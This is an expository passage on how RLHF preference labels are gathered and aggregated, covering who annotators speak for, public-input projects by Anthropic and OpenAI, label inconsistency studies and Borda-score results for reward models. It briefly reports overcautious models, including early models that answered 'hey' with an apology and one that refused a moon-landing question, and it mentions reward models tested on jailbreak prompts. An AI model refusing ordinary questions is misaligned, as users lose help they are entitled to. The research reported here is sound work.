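Coyne asks what reason a developer has to follow annotators when it disagrees with them. On the *extension* model, it has none. The annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, so the designers can overrule any label they wouldn't have given. On the *evidence* model, the annotators know something useful, either about the facts or about what a community thinks, and it would be irrational to ignore them. On the *authority* model, the developer should follow the annotators because of who they are, even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" that can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. But a ruling on what counts as harmful must still be a reasonable view of harm.

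Suppose Northfield's designers want the chatbot to refuse all questions about abortion, but most annotators prefer replies that answer them. On the extension model, Northfield should correct the annotators. On the evidence model, it should ask whether the annotators have noticed something, perhaps that refusals leave patients worse informed. On the authority model, it should let the chatbot answer.

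Each model also implies a different way to run the labelling:

| Model | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Against the designers' answers or one another's | One winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Against one another's answers | One winner is usually enough |
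| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what others think | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to give this reply? | Not by agreement | Depends on what is fair |

The last two columns differ because disagreement means different things in each. If there is a right answer, annotators who disagree can't all have it, so it makes sense to measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often they give the same label to the same item. Taking the majority label also helps; for example, if three nurses each judge a dose correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if 60% of a community finds a joke offensive and 40% doesn't, the developer wants to know that split, and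 recording only "offensive" loses it.

Under the authority model, choosing a voting rule is a moral question. Coyne starts from majority rule, which people often accept even when they lose, especially if they will win other votes. A minority that loses every time has less reason to accept majority rule, so some groups' votes may need extra weight.

### When the models conflict

The authority and evidence models can support each other. A jury's verdict carries weight both because juries tend to get the facts right and because their members are randomly selected, a comparison Coyne takes from the philosopher David Estlund. The extension and evidence models usually conflict, because the designers' opinion and the truth are different targets, unless the designers only want annotators to find the truth.

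Annotators can't both serve as an extension of the designers and have public authority, because they have authority only if they represent the public independently of the designers. Suppose Northfield recruits a representative group of patients, drops those who disagree with its staff, coaches the rest with worked examples and corrects any labels it still dislikes. The labels will match the staff's views because Northfield made them match, and the group will no longer represent patients.

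Coyne describes three ways developers go wrong by mixing the models. In *self-defeat*, one part of the process undermines another, as when a developer recruits people who face many different kinds of harm and then averages their answers. In *fragmentation*, vague instructions leave annotators applying different standards. In *misattribution*, the way a developer describes its training doesn't match how the training works.

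For example, suppose the chatbot talks a patient out of a valid claim, and Northfield replies that a panel of patients had preferred answers like that. Northfield could at least claim a good reason not to interfere if it had left the panel free to decide, but if it had screened and corrected the panel, the decision was its own. Coyne calls the reply in that case "responsibility laundering", adapting the term "agency laundering" from Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. A developer that openly follows the extension model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, avoids this. Coyne sees that as an advantage because somebody clearly remains answerable for the harm a chatbot does.

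### Different questions for different people

Coyne advises developers to split labelling into separate questions, each with its own annotators, instructions and checks. The developer can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because tone has no correct answer and the product is the developer's own. To judge whether a medication dose is right, the developer needs evidence from people who know the subject. To judge whether it is offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs, it needs evidence about community standards. Coyne thinks that whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer is a matter for public authority and needs democratic input, even though there is a fact about who won.

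The advice fits the warfarin case well. A nurse can judge whether a reply is safe, and nobody needs to poll the public about it. The company can choose how friendly the reply sounds. If the company asks only which reply is better, a nurse might pick a warm but less accurate one, and the dataset wouldn't show why.

Separate labels still have to shape one model, so somebody must decide how much each kind counts. A developer could let a public panel rule on political questions and then give its scores so little weight that they hardly affect the model. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that any single reward already contains such weights, and that developers can also ask who should set them. That is a fair reply, but it means that a panel with no control over the weights may have very little power.

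### Choosing people by lot

Coyne thinks a group of annotators could acquire authority, provided that the group is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by it. For the first condition, Coyne draws on philosophers such as Alexander Guerrero, who argued in *Against Elections* (2014) for choosing political representatives by lottery.

Random selection gives everyone the same chance of being picked, so rich and well-connected people get no extra say, and a large group will roughly resemble the population. It also prevents the developer from filling the panel with people who share its views. Few people would want one randomly chosen stranger to decide how a chatbot discusses elections, but a panel of a thousand is easier to accept.

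A fair sample isn't enough to give labels public authority. If a supermarket chose a thousand residents at random and they voted to ban meat from the town, nobody would have to stop eating it. Jurors can decide a case because the law gives them power over a limited question, but no law gives a chatbot panel power over the people who use the chatbot.

The supermarket could still let those thousand residents choose what it stocks, because that decision is its own to hand over. Coyne's authority model works the same way, since the annotators' decisions give the developer reasons to act but don't command users. Governments likewise create independent agencies and then leave them to decide. A panel can therefore have real authority even if the developer sets it up, but not if the developer overrules it whenever it dislikes the result.

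Ordinary annotators meet neither condition. They signed up with a vendor and passed its tests, and the developer can discard any label it thinks is wrong. They usually don't know they are deciding anything for anyone else. A nurse who picks the less dangerous of two replies is doing something quite different from representing patients in a vote on what a chatbot may tell them. The PRISM study came closer, since two of its samples were roughly representative and nobody told participants what to prefer, but their ratings didn't bind any developer.

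### The case against public control

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that these calls don't answer a real demand for legitimacy, that they duplicate existing institutions, that participation uses up resources in ways that create injustice, that the public can overlook moral problems, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate the calls. He would rather make the existing administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

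These objections have some force against a panel for Northfield. Insurance regulators can already investigate and fine a company that talks patients out of valid claims. A panel would take many hours of people's time, and seriously ill patients, who have the most at stake, might be least able to take part.

The objections are weaker for political questions. Many people would worry more about a regulator with the power to dictate what chatbots say about elections than about a company with the same power. A randomly chosen panel independent of both might be a reasonable alternative, though Himmelreich's worry about popular oversights would still apply. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratizing AI that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they accept that it may have real drawbacks.

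Companies can also claim the right to decide how their products answer users. Coyne takes this claim seriously because a company's reputation depends on those answers and the company may also have an interest in free speech. Coyne thinks this strongly supports the extension model for style and helpfulness, and supports it to some extent for everything else. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, is an example of this approach. It describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude and calls itself "the final authority on our vision for Claude". When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected the document to evolve.

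The claim is most convincing when users have alternatives and know whose standards they are getting, as newspaper readers do. It is weaker when an employer or public service chooses the chatbot for them. OpenAI has said that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, and both companies have asked members of the public to help with their written principles.

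### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles that a public chose together. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers excluded people who hadn't recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family. In pilots without this filter, many people submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

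Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They started with 21 example statements from the researchers, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfill, which left 275 statements.

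Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then gave each statement $s$ a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $G$ is the set of opinion groups, and the formula multiplies each group's estimated probability of agreeing. If 86% of each of two groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.74, which is above the cut-off of 0.723. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.475 and fails. It would fail even if the first group were twice as large as the second, in which case 80% of all participants would agree with it.

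*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. But the formula also gives each group something close to a veto, because no statement could pass unless at least 72.3% of each group agreed. It doesn't protect smaller minorities within a group. It also removes the questions on which the two groups disagreed most. The rejected statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Coyne thinks public authority matters most when reasonable people persistently disagree, but on these questions the public constitution gave the model no answer.

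The public's principles overlapped with about half of the ideas in Anthropic's constitution, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in whether they used the public's principles or Anthropic's. The models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and people found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model's answers to opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give political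 opinions.

The researchers made many of the decisions about how to turn votes into training. They chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. Both models also learned to be helpful from the same human preference labels, which the public had no part in choosing. Anthropic's post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that early versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for their previous replies. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. This was probably sensible, but participants hadn't voted on how to balance harmlessness against helpfulness.

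Huang and colleagues do not claim that their participants expressed the will of the US public. The two models were experiments, and Anthropic kept control of the constitution for its products. It later added one principle from this research, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's public input on its rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Without reading the rules, each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four replies to each and explained the ranking.

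A language model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time, but this is an imperfect measure of support for the rules. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

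OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposals. In one, a model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others.

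OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, lists several of the outcomes. One adopted change clarifies that a model may write persuasive political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign, provided it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to its audience, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed that change to work on safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still prohibited erotica by default, though the company was exploring how to allow it.

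OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants about political messages. Participants had compared replies to individual prompts without being asked to consider the wider social effects, and someone can like a message written for them without wanting campaigns to send millions of them. OpenAI's rules for political campaigns still ban individualized messages, even if a person checks each one before sending it. But a panel with authority would have heard this argument and then decided for itself. OpenAI instead weighed participants' answers alongside other considerations, which fits Coyne's evidence model. It also didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views, and it acknowledged that such a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy. In 2026, OpenAI described this work as a "public feedback" mechanism, a more modest claim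 than saying that the public decides.

A follow-up used criteria that the same participants had written or rated for each prompt. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, along with a shorter version that keeps up to four popular and compatible ones per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and state that the criteria represent those participants' views, not OpenAI's.

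## Whether labels record what annotators prefer

People who have to choose between two replies will usually pick one, even if they have no opinion. All four views nevertheless assume that a label reflects what the annotator thinks. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether labels record preferences before they work out how to combine them.

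### Answers without a settled view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same policy question twice, months apart, gave answers that were almost unrelated. He called these answers non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion but respond anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The nurse might see "Hi there! How can I help you today?" beside "Hello! What can I do for you?" on a form with two buttons. She has no preference and clicks the one on the left, and the dataset records that greeting as chosen.

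The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no existing preference, so they construct one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. That makes the preference sensitive to wording. For example, people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. An annotator who has just read several rambling replies might sincerely choose the blunt answer for the panicking presenter because it is short. The next day, after a bad meeting of her own, she might just as sincerely choose the warm one.

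Annotators with firm views can also interpret the same question differently. Suppose two of them choose the more helpful of two replies to someone just diagnosed with diabetes. One reply explains how insulin works, and the other acknowledges the shock and suggests questions for the doctor. The first annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, and the second takes it to mean supportive. They might agree completely that the patient needs both, and differ only over the word. Asking them again wouldn't reveal this, because each would give the same answer every time. A developer would have to ask them what they took the word to mean, or compare how different groups answer many related items.

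### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM's participants scored chatbot replies. For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

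Their main analysis found 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, or 20% of the similar pairs, while an appendix puts the rate at 55%. Neither figure is a good measure of wavering. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same reply, and people can sensibly give different scores to different replies. The best evidence is a set of 44 cases in which someone gave very different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases by hand:

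| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

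These categories are interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no real preference that would produce such scores. But PRISM participants often saw several replies together, so a greeting might have scored lower beside a better one. The researchers also selected the cases because they were inconsistent, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are.

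PluriHarms had nobody rate the same prompt twice, so it tested consistency by comparing each annotator's harm scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words, and 17% of the paired scores on these differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful, but in 8% of cases the annotator scored the milder one over 15 points higher.

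Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of this, because the data excluded people who failed attention checks. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one pair is doubtful. One prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. Someone could reasonably think the second is riskier.

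### What a consistency filter would remove

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what would happen if a developer dropped the less consistent annotators. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$:

$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\mathrm{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

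The ratio is the variance of an annotator's scores within a theme divided by the average variance of random sets of the same person's scores, each as large as the theme. A ratio near zero means the annotator scores everything in the theme alike, and a ratio near one means their scores vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. The calculation used only themes in which the annotator had rated at least five prompts. The filter keeps annotators whose ratio is below the median.

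The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much.

To see whether this would change decisions, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The paper's main text reports that filtering flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure seems to be the sum of two counts in the appendix. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half did so on 11. The filter alone apparently flipped 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

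More seriously, the ratio can make careful judgement look like a weak preference. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose five privacy prompts run from a question about how schools store records to a request for a particular child's address. An annotator who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a variance of 800, while one who gives them all 90 has a variance of zero. If the first annotator's scores vary about as much across the whole dataset, her ratio is about one, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But she might give the same five scores next year, and the ratio doesn't measure whether annotators would repeat their scores.

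The filter could also remove people with unusual but real views. Someone might think that adults may take any risk with their own lives but none with other people's. On prompts about drugs, they would score questions about personal use near 0 and questions about supplying others near 100. Their principle is coherent, but it splits their scores within the theme and produces a high ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that apparent inconsistency could reflect values they don't understand, and that filtering may discard valid data.

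They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude any one demographic group. It would still make the verdicts stricter, because the annotators it drops are more permissive. A developer who used it would therefore be deciding how cautious the model should be, as well as cleaning the data. Whether such filtering produces a better reward model is an open question.

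### Changing the form

Labels also depend on how the developer asks for them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students use two formats to label 720 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. In one, students rated each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies and chose the better one or neither. Each student labelled the same items in both formats at different times, and two students labelled each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

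| Comparison | Same preference |
|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing between the replies | 59% |
| Two students, both rating the replies separately | 54% |
| One student, choosing and rating | 60% |

A student's choices in the two formats matched only about as often as different students' choices in the same format. Most of the mismatches were mild, with the student preferring one reply in one format and neither in the other. In 12% of cases, the student's preference reversed between formats.

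The contentious items also differed between formats. When Dsouza and Kovatchev identified the items on which two students strongly disagreed, the overlap between the formats was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the formats may measure different things. That may be right, but no student repeated the same format, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary changes of mind. With two students per item, chance also strongly influences which items look contentious.

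Replacing the students with language models made a bigger difference. Dsouza and Kovatchev treated the reply to which a model assigned a higher probability as the one it preferred. The models mostly agreed with one another, but the items they disagreed on were almost entirely different from those the students disagreed on. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the models that judge answers today.

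*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran a small retest in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons in the same format after three days. They favoured the same reply in 68% of them. They were more consistent when they had first called a reply "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%). The paper then used only the "much better" labels to test models.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies. In four cases, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They did not object to 91% of the swaps. One person had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other reply as "specific and accurate" although it contained errors.

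This is good evidence that annotators' explanations can be unreliable. It is weaker evidence that their choices were arbitrary, because the page showed only one reply and they had little reason to suspect a trick. Some justified the choice with points from the reply they had originally picked, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps.

### Who decides what "better" means

Clearer instructions would reduce misunderstandings, but they would also change whose view the labels record. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups can interpret in their own way. Nearly everyone can support aligning AI with human values if those values are left unspecified. "Alignment" has a definite meaning only when someone chooses which traits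 matter, writes the guidelines and hires the annotators.

DeepMind's GopherCite project asked annotators for good answers, but its guidelines added that "answers which make you read less are better". If those annotators favoured short replies, their labels don't show that people prefer brevity, because the annotators may have been following the guidelines. Google's LaMDA project also gave annotators detailed definitions of safety, based on the company's own AI principles. Chatbot Arena lets visitors decide for themselves what "better" means.

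Kirk and colleagues call detailed definitions prescriptive and open ones descriptive, and don't recommend either in general. Prescriptive guidelines suit developers who want one standard applied consistently, while descriptive ones suit those who want to learn how people differ. With descriptive guidelines, however, some of the differences may come from annotators reading the question differently. Definitions matter less for traits such as length, since anyone can see which of two replies is longer. Kirk and colleagues ask developers to make clear which approach they have taken, so that nobody mistakes a company's standard for a universal one.

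### Whether a wavering choice still carries information

A defender of preference labels can reply that people don't have to be consistent for their choices to be informative. On a random utility model, a person's feeling about a reply at any moment is a stable score plus a random amount:

$$u(y) = r(y) + \varepsilon_y$$

The person picks whichever reply has the higher $u$ at that moment. If the random amounts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of each choice is exactly the one given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Reward models therefore already allow for some inconsistency in a person's choices.

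Suppose an annotator picks her favoured reply with probability $p$ each time. If her choices are independent, two of them match with probability:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

$p$ must be 0.8 for the two to match 68% of the time, as in the three-day retest. If all the comparisons were equally hard, people who contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases could still have favoured one reply four times out of five. Non-attitudes also fit the model. If annotators choose between two greetings at random, the greetings should get about the same score, which is the right result.

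Ghafouri and colleagues are open to better models of noise, but they argue that many of the errors are systematic, because wording and task design push people in the same direction, and that collecting more labels doesn't cancel this out. Their data give some support to both sides. For the two prompts about weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the individual differences almost entirely cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If those prompts are equivalent, asking more people would measure the effect of the wording more precisely without removing it.

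Even random labeling errors can have a systematic effect on a reward model. When Wu randomly swapped 10% of the labels in a training set, the model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by less than one percentage point. But as the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 30%, the model had less to learn from the labels, and the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

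### Agreeing to the use of an answer

A label can be useful for training without showing what the annotator wants. This makes little difference to consent to use. The nurse can validly consent to Northfield training on all her labels, including her arbitrary choice between two greetings, just as an artist can sell a sketch without caring how it turned out.

But Northfield can't present that choice as what she wanted. If it tells patients that nurses wanted the chatbot to greet them this way, it makes a claim about her that her consent doesn't support. To support that claim, Northfield would need evidence that she would give the same answer on another day or to a reworded question, and that she understood the question the way Northfield describes it.

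Many labels would probably pass that test. The nurse would presumably reject advice to stop taking warfarin no matter how often Northfield asked. A preference formed on the spot can also become a settled view. Most people have never thought about how a chatbot should discuss conspiracy theories, but they may stand by what they decide when asked.

Developers can check some of this cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest letting annotators say they are unsure and repeating about 5% of items, which would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Repeated items would show whether an annotator's answers are stable, but not whether she and the developer mean the same thing by "helpful".

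Someone who holds the public authority view could object that a vote counts even if the voter has no settled opinion and tossed a coin. But the voter knows she is taking part in a decision, and the election rules make her ballot count. A panel whose rulings bind a developer could work the same way. Ordinary annotators have no such role, so a developer that uses their labels to show what the public wants needs answers that people would stand by.

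Some annotators do try to influence the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes earlier findings that people sometimes override their judgement when they believe their answers will shape a system. The nurse might prefer a brisk reply but choose a more cautious one so that the chatbot learns to be careful with patients. Her label would be wrong about which reply she prefers, but it would be better evidence of how she wants the chatbot to behave.

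## What a single reward does with disagreement

Even if every label recorded a firm preference, annotators would still disagree with one another, and a reward model can give each reply only one score. Take the person panicking about tomorrow's presentation, and suppose that 60 out of every 100 labels favour the warm reply over the blunt one. If $d$ is the warm reply's lead in score, the average loss per label is:

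$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(d) \;-\; 0.4\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, so the fitted lead is $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) gives the general formula, in which a reply favoured by a share $p$ of the labels has a fitted lead of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the labels are unanimous, no finite lead is large enough, and training pushes the two scores apart until something such as a penalty on large scores stops it.

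Very different groups of people could have produced those 60 labels. In one group, everybody finds the replies about equally good and picks the warm one 60% of the time. In another, 60 people always pick the warm reply and 40 always pick the blunt one. The fitted lead is 0.41 in both cases. A developer could tell the groups apart by asking each person twice, since the two answers would match 52% of the time in the first group ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$) and every time in the second. But the standard loss ignores who gave which label, so the repeated answers wouldn't change the fit.

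Training the language model then exaggerates the majority's lead. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of the warm reply against the blunt one by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.2$ that is $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply, the trained model gives the warm one 88% of the time. Other values of $\beta$ give other results:

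| $\beta$ | Warm reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

The labels are the same in every row. How often users see the less popular reply depends on a setting that the developer chooses and annotators probably never hear about.

### Three replies

Suppose 100 other people compare three replies. Reply A opens with a joke about picturing the audience in their underwear, B is the warm reply and C is the blunt one. Fifty-five people love the joke and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 45 find it crass and rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, while all 100 people prefer B to C.

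A reply's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another reply drawn at random from the candidates. If a reply's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the scores are:

$$A:\ \tfrac{0.50+0.55+0.55}{3} \approx 0.53 \qquad B:\ \tfrac{0.45+0.50+1.00}{3} = 0.65 \qquad C:\ \tfrac{0.45+0.00+0.50}{3} \approx 0.32$$

B has the highest score, although a majority prefers A to it. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of labels on each pair puts the replies in the same order. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so A's reward can be set to zero. The best fit is the one where each reply's predicted win rates add up to its real ones, and solving for this numerically gives rewards of about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The sums check out:

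- For A, the predicted win rates are 0.37 against B and 0.73 against C. They add up to 1.10, as do the real rates of 0.55 and 0.55.
- For B, they are 0.63 against A and 0.82 against C. They add up to 1.45, as do 0.45 and 1.00.
- For C, they are 0.27 against A and 0.18 against B. They add up to 0.45, as do 0.45 and zero.

The totals are right, but every individual prediction is wrong:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first reply | What the rewards imply |
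|---|---|---|
| B against A | 45% | 63% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

More labels wouldn't fix this, because no three scores can reproduce these percentages. With $\beta = 0.2$ and equal starting odds, the trained model gives B 93% of the time, A about 7% and C almost never. Without a penalty for drift, it would always give B. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a fully optimised model settles on the reply with the best average rank even though a majority prefers another.

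### Why the fit follows Borda scores

The match between rewards and Borda scores is no accident of the numbers. For a single prompt, it follows from four assumptions:

- Each pair consists of two independent draws from the same distribution $D$ over the candidate replies.
- There are enough labels to know the share $P(y \succ z)$ of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, for every pair.
- The reward model can assign any score to any reply, regardless of the other scores.
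- Some finite set of scores fits best.

Write the Borda score as $\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[P(y \succ z)]$. The theorem states that the best-fitting reward $r^*$ ranks one reply above another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in any one reply's score can't lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is zero. Working out the derivative gives:

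$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(z))\big]$$

The left side is the reply's real average win rate, and the right side is the one the rewards predict. Replacing $r^*(y)$ on the right with a variable $t$, while keeping the fitted rewards $r^*(z)$ fixed, gives $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t - r^*(z))]$. This function is the same for every reply and always rises with $t$, so one reply has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

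Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a version for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their version adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite best fit even when some labels are unanimous.

Real training departs from these assumptions. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that an election has a fixed list of candidates, and that theorists often assume every voter ranks them all. Annotators each see a few pairs from an unlimited set of possible replies, and the reward model must also score replies that nobody has compared. The theorem therefore describes the optimum of the training loss under ideal conditions, but doesn't guarantee that a particular reward model ranks replies by Borda score.

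The third assumption matters most. A real reward model scores every reply with the same parameters, so raising one score shifts others. For example, if annotators mostly prefer short replies, a reward model that can detect only length learns that shorter is better. It would then score an answer about ibuprofen higher without a one-line warning about warfarin, even if every annotator preferred the answer with the warning. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that this kind of failure can happen with any reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, under the usual loss and many others. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer reward models. If scores are unrestricted, the reward always preserves a unanimous preference.

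### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood, or interpretation of the instructions. The theorem applies to all of these because fitting a single reward averages over whatever is hidden.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help high-school students with university admissions, using feedback from its customers. Most of these customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention it less. This makes replies slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who can't afford university without a grant.

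A Borda score doesn't reflect how much the grant matters to those few. It depends only on where each person ranks a reply, so a reply that would ruin someone's plans and one that is merely a bit dull can both count as last place. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no other way of processing the comparisons can always rank replies by their average benefit, even with unlimited labels, because populations with different averages can produce identical comparisons.

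They found that disagreement causes less of a problem when it resembles random error. If people's feelings about each reply vary around its average in the same way for every reply, and a weak further condition holds, the fitted rewards do rank replies by average benefit. This might roughly describe annotators who are tired or guessing, but it doesn't describe the Pell Grant example, where one reply divides people far more than the other.

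Hidden context can also come from the developer. Anthropic published a dataset in which some labels record which reply is more helpful and others record which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply:

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
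|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

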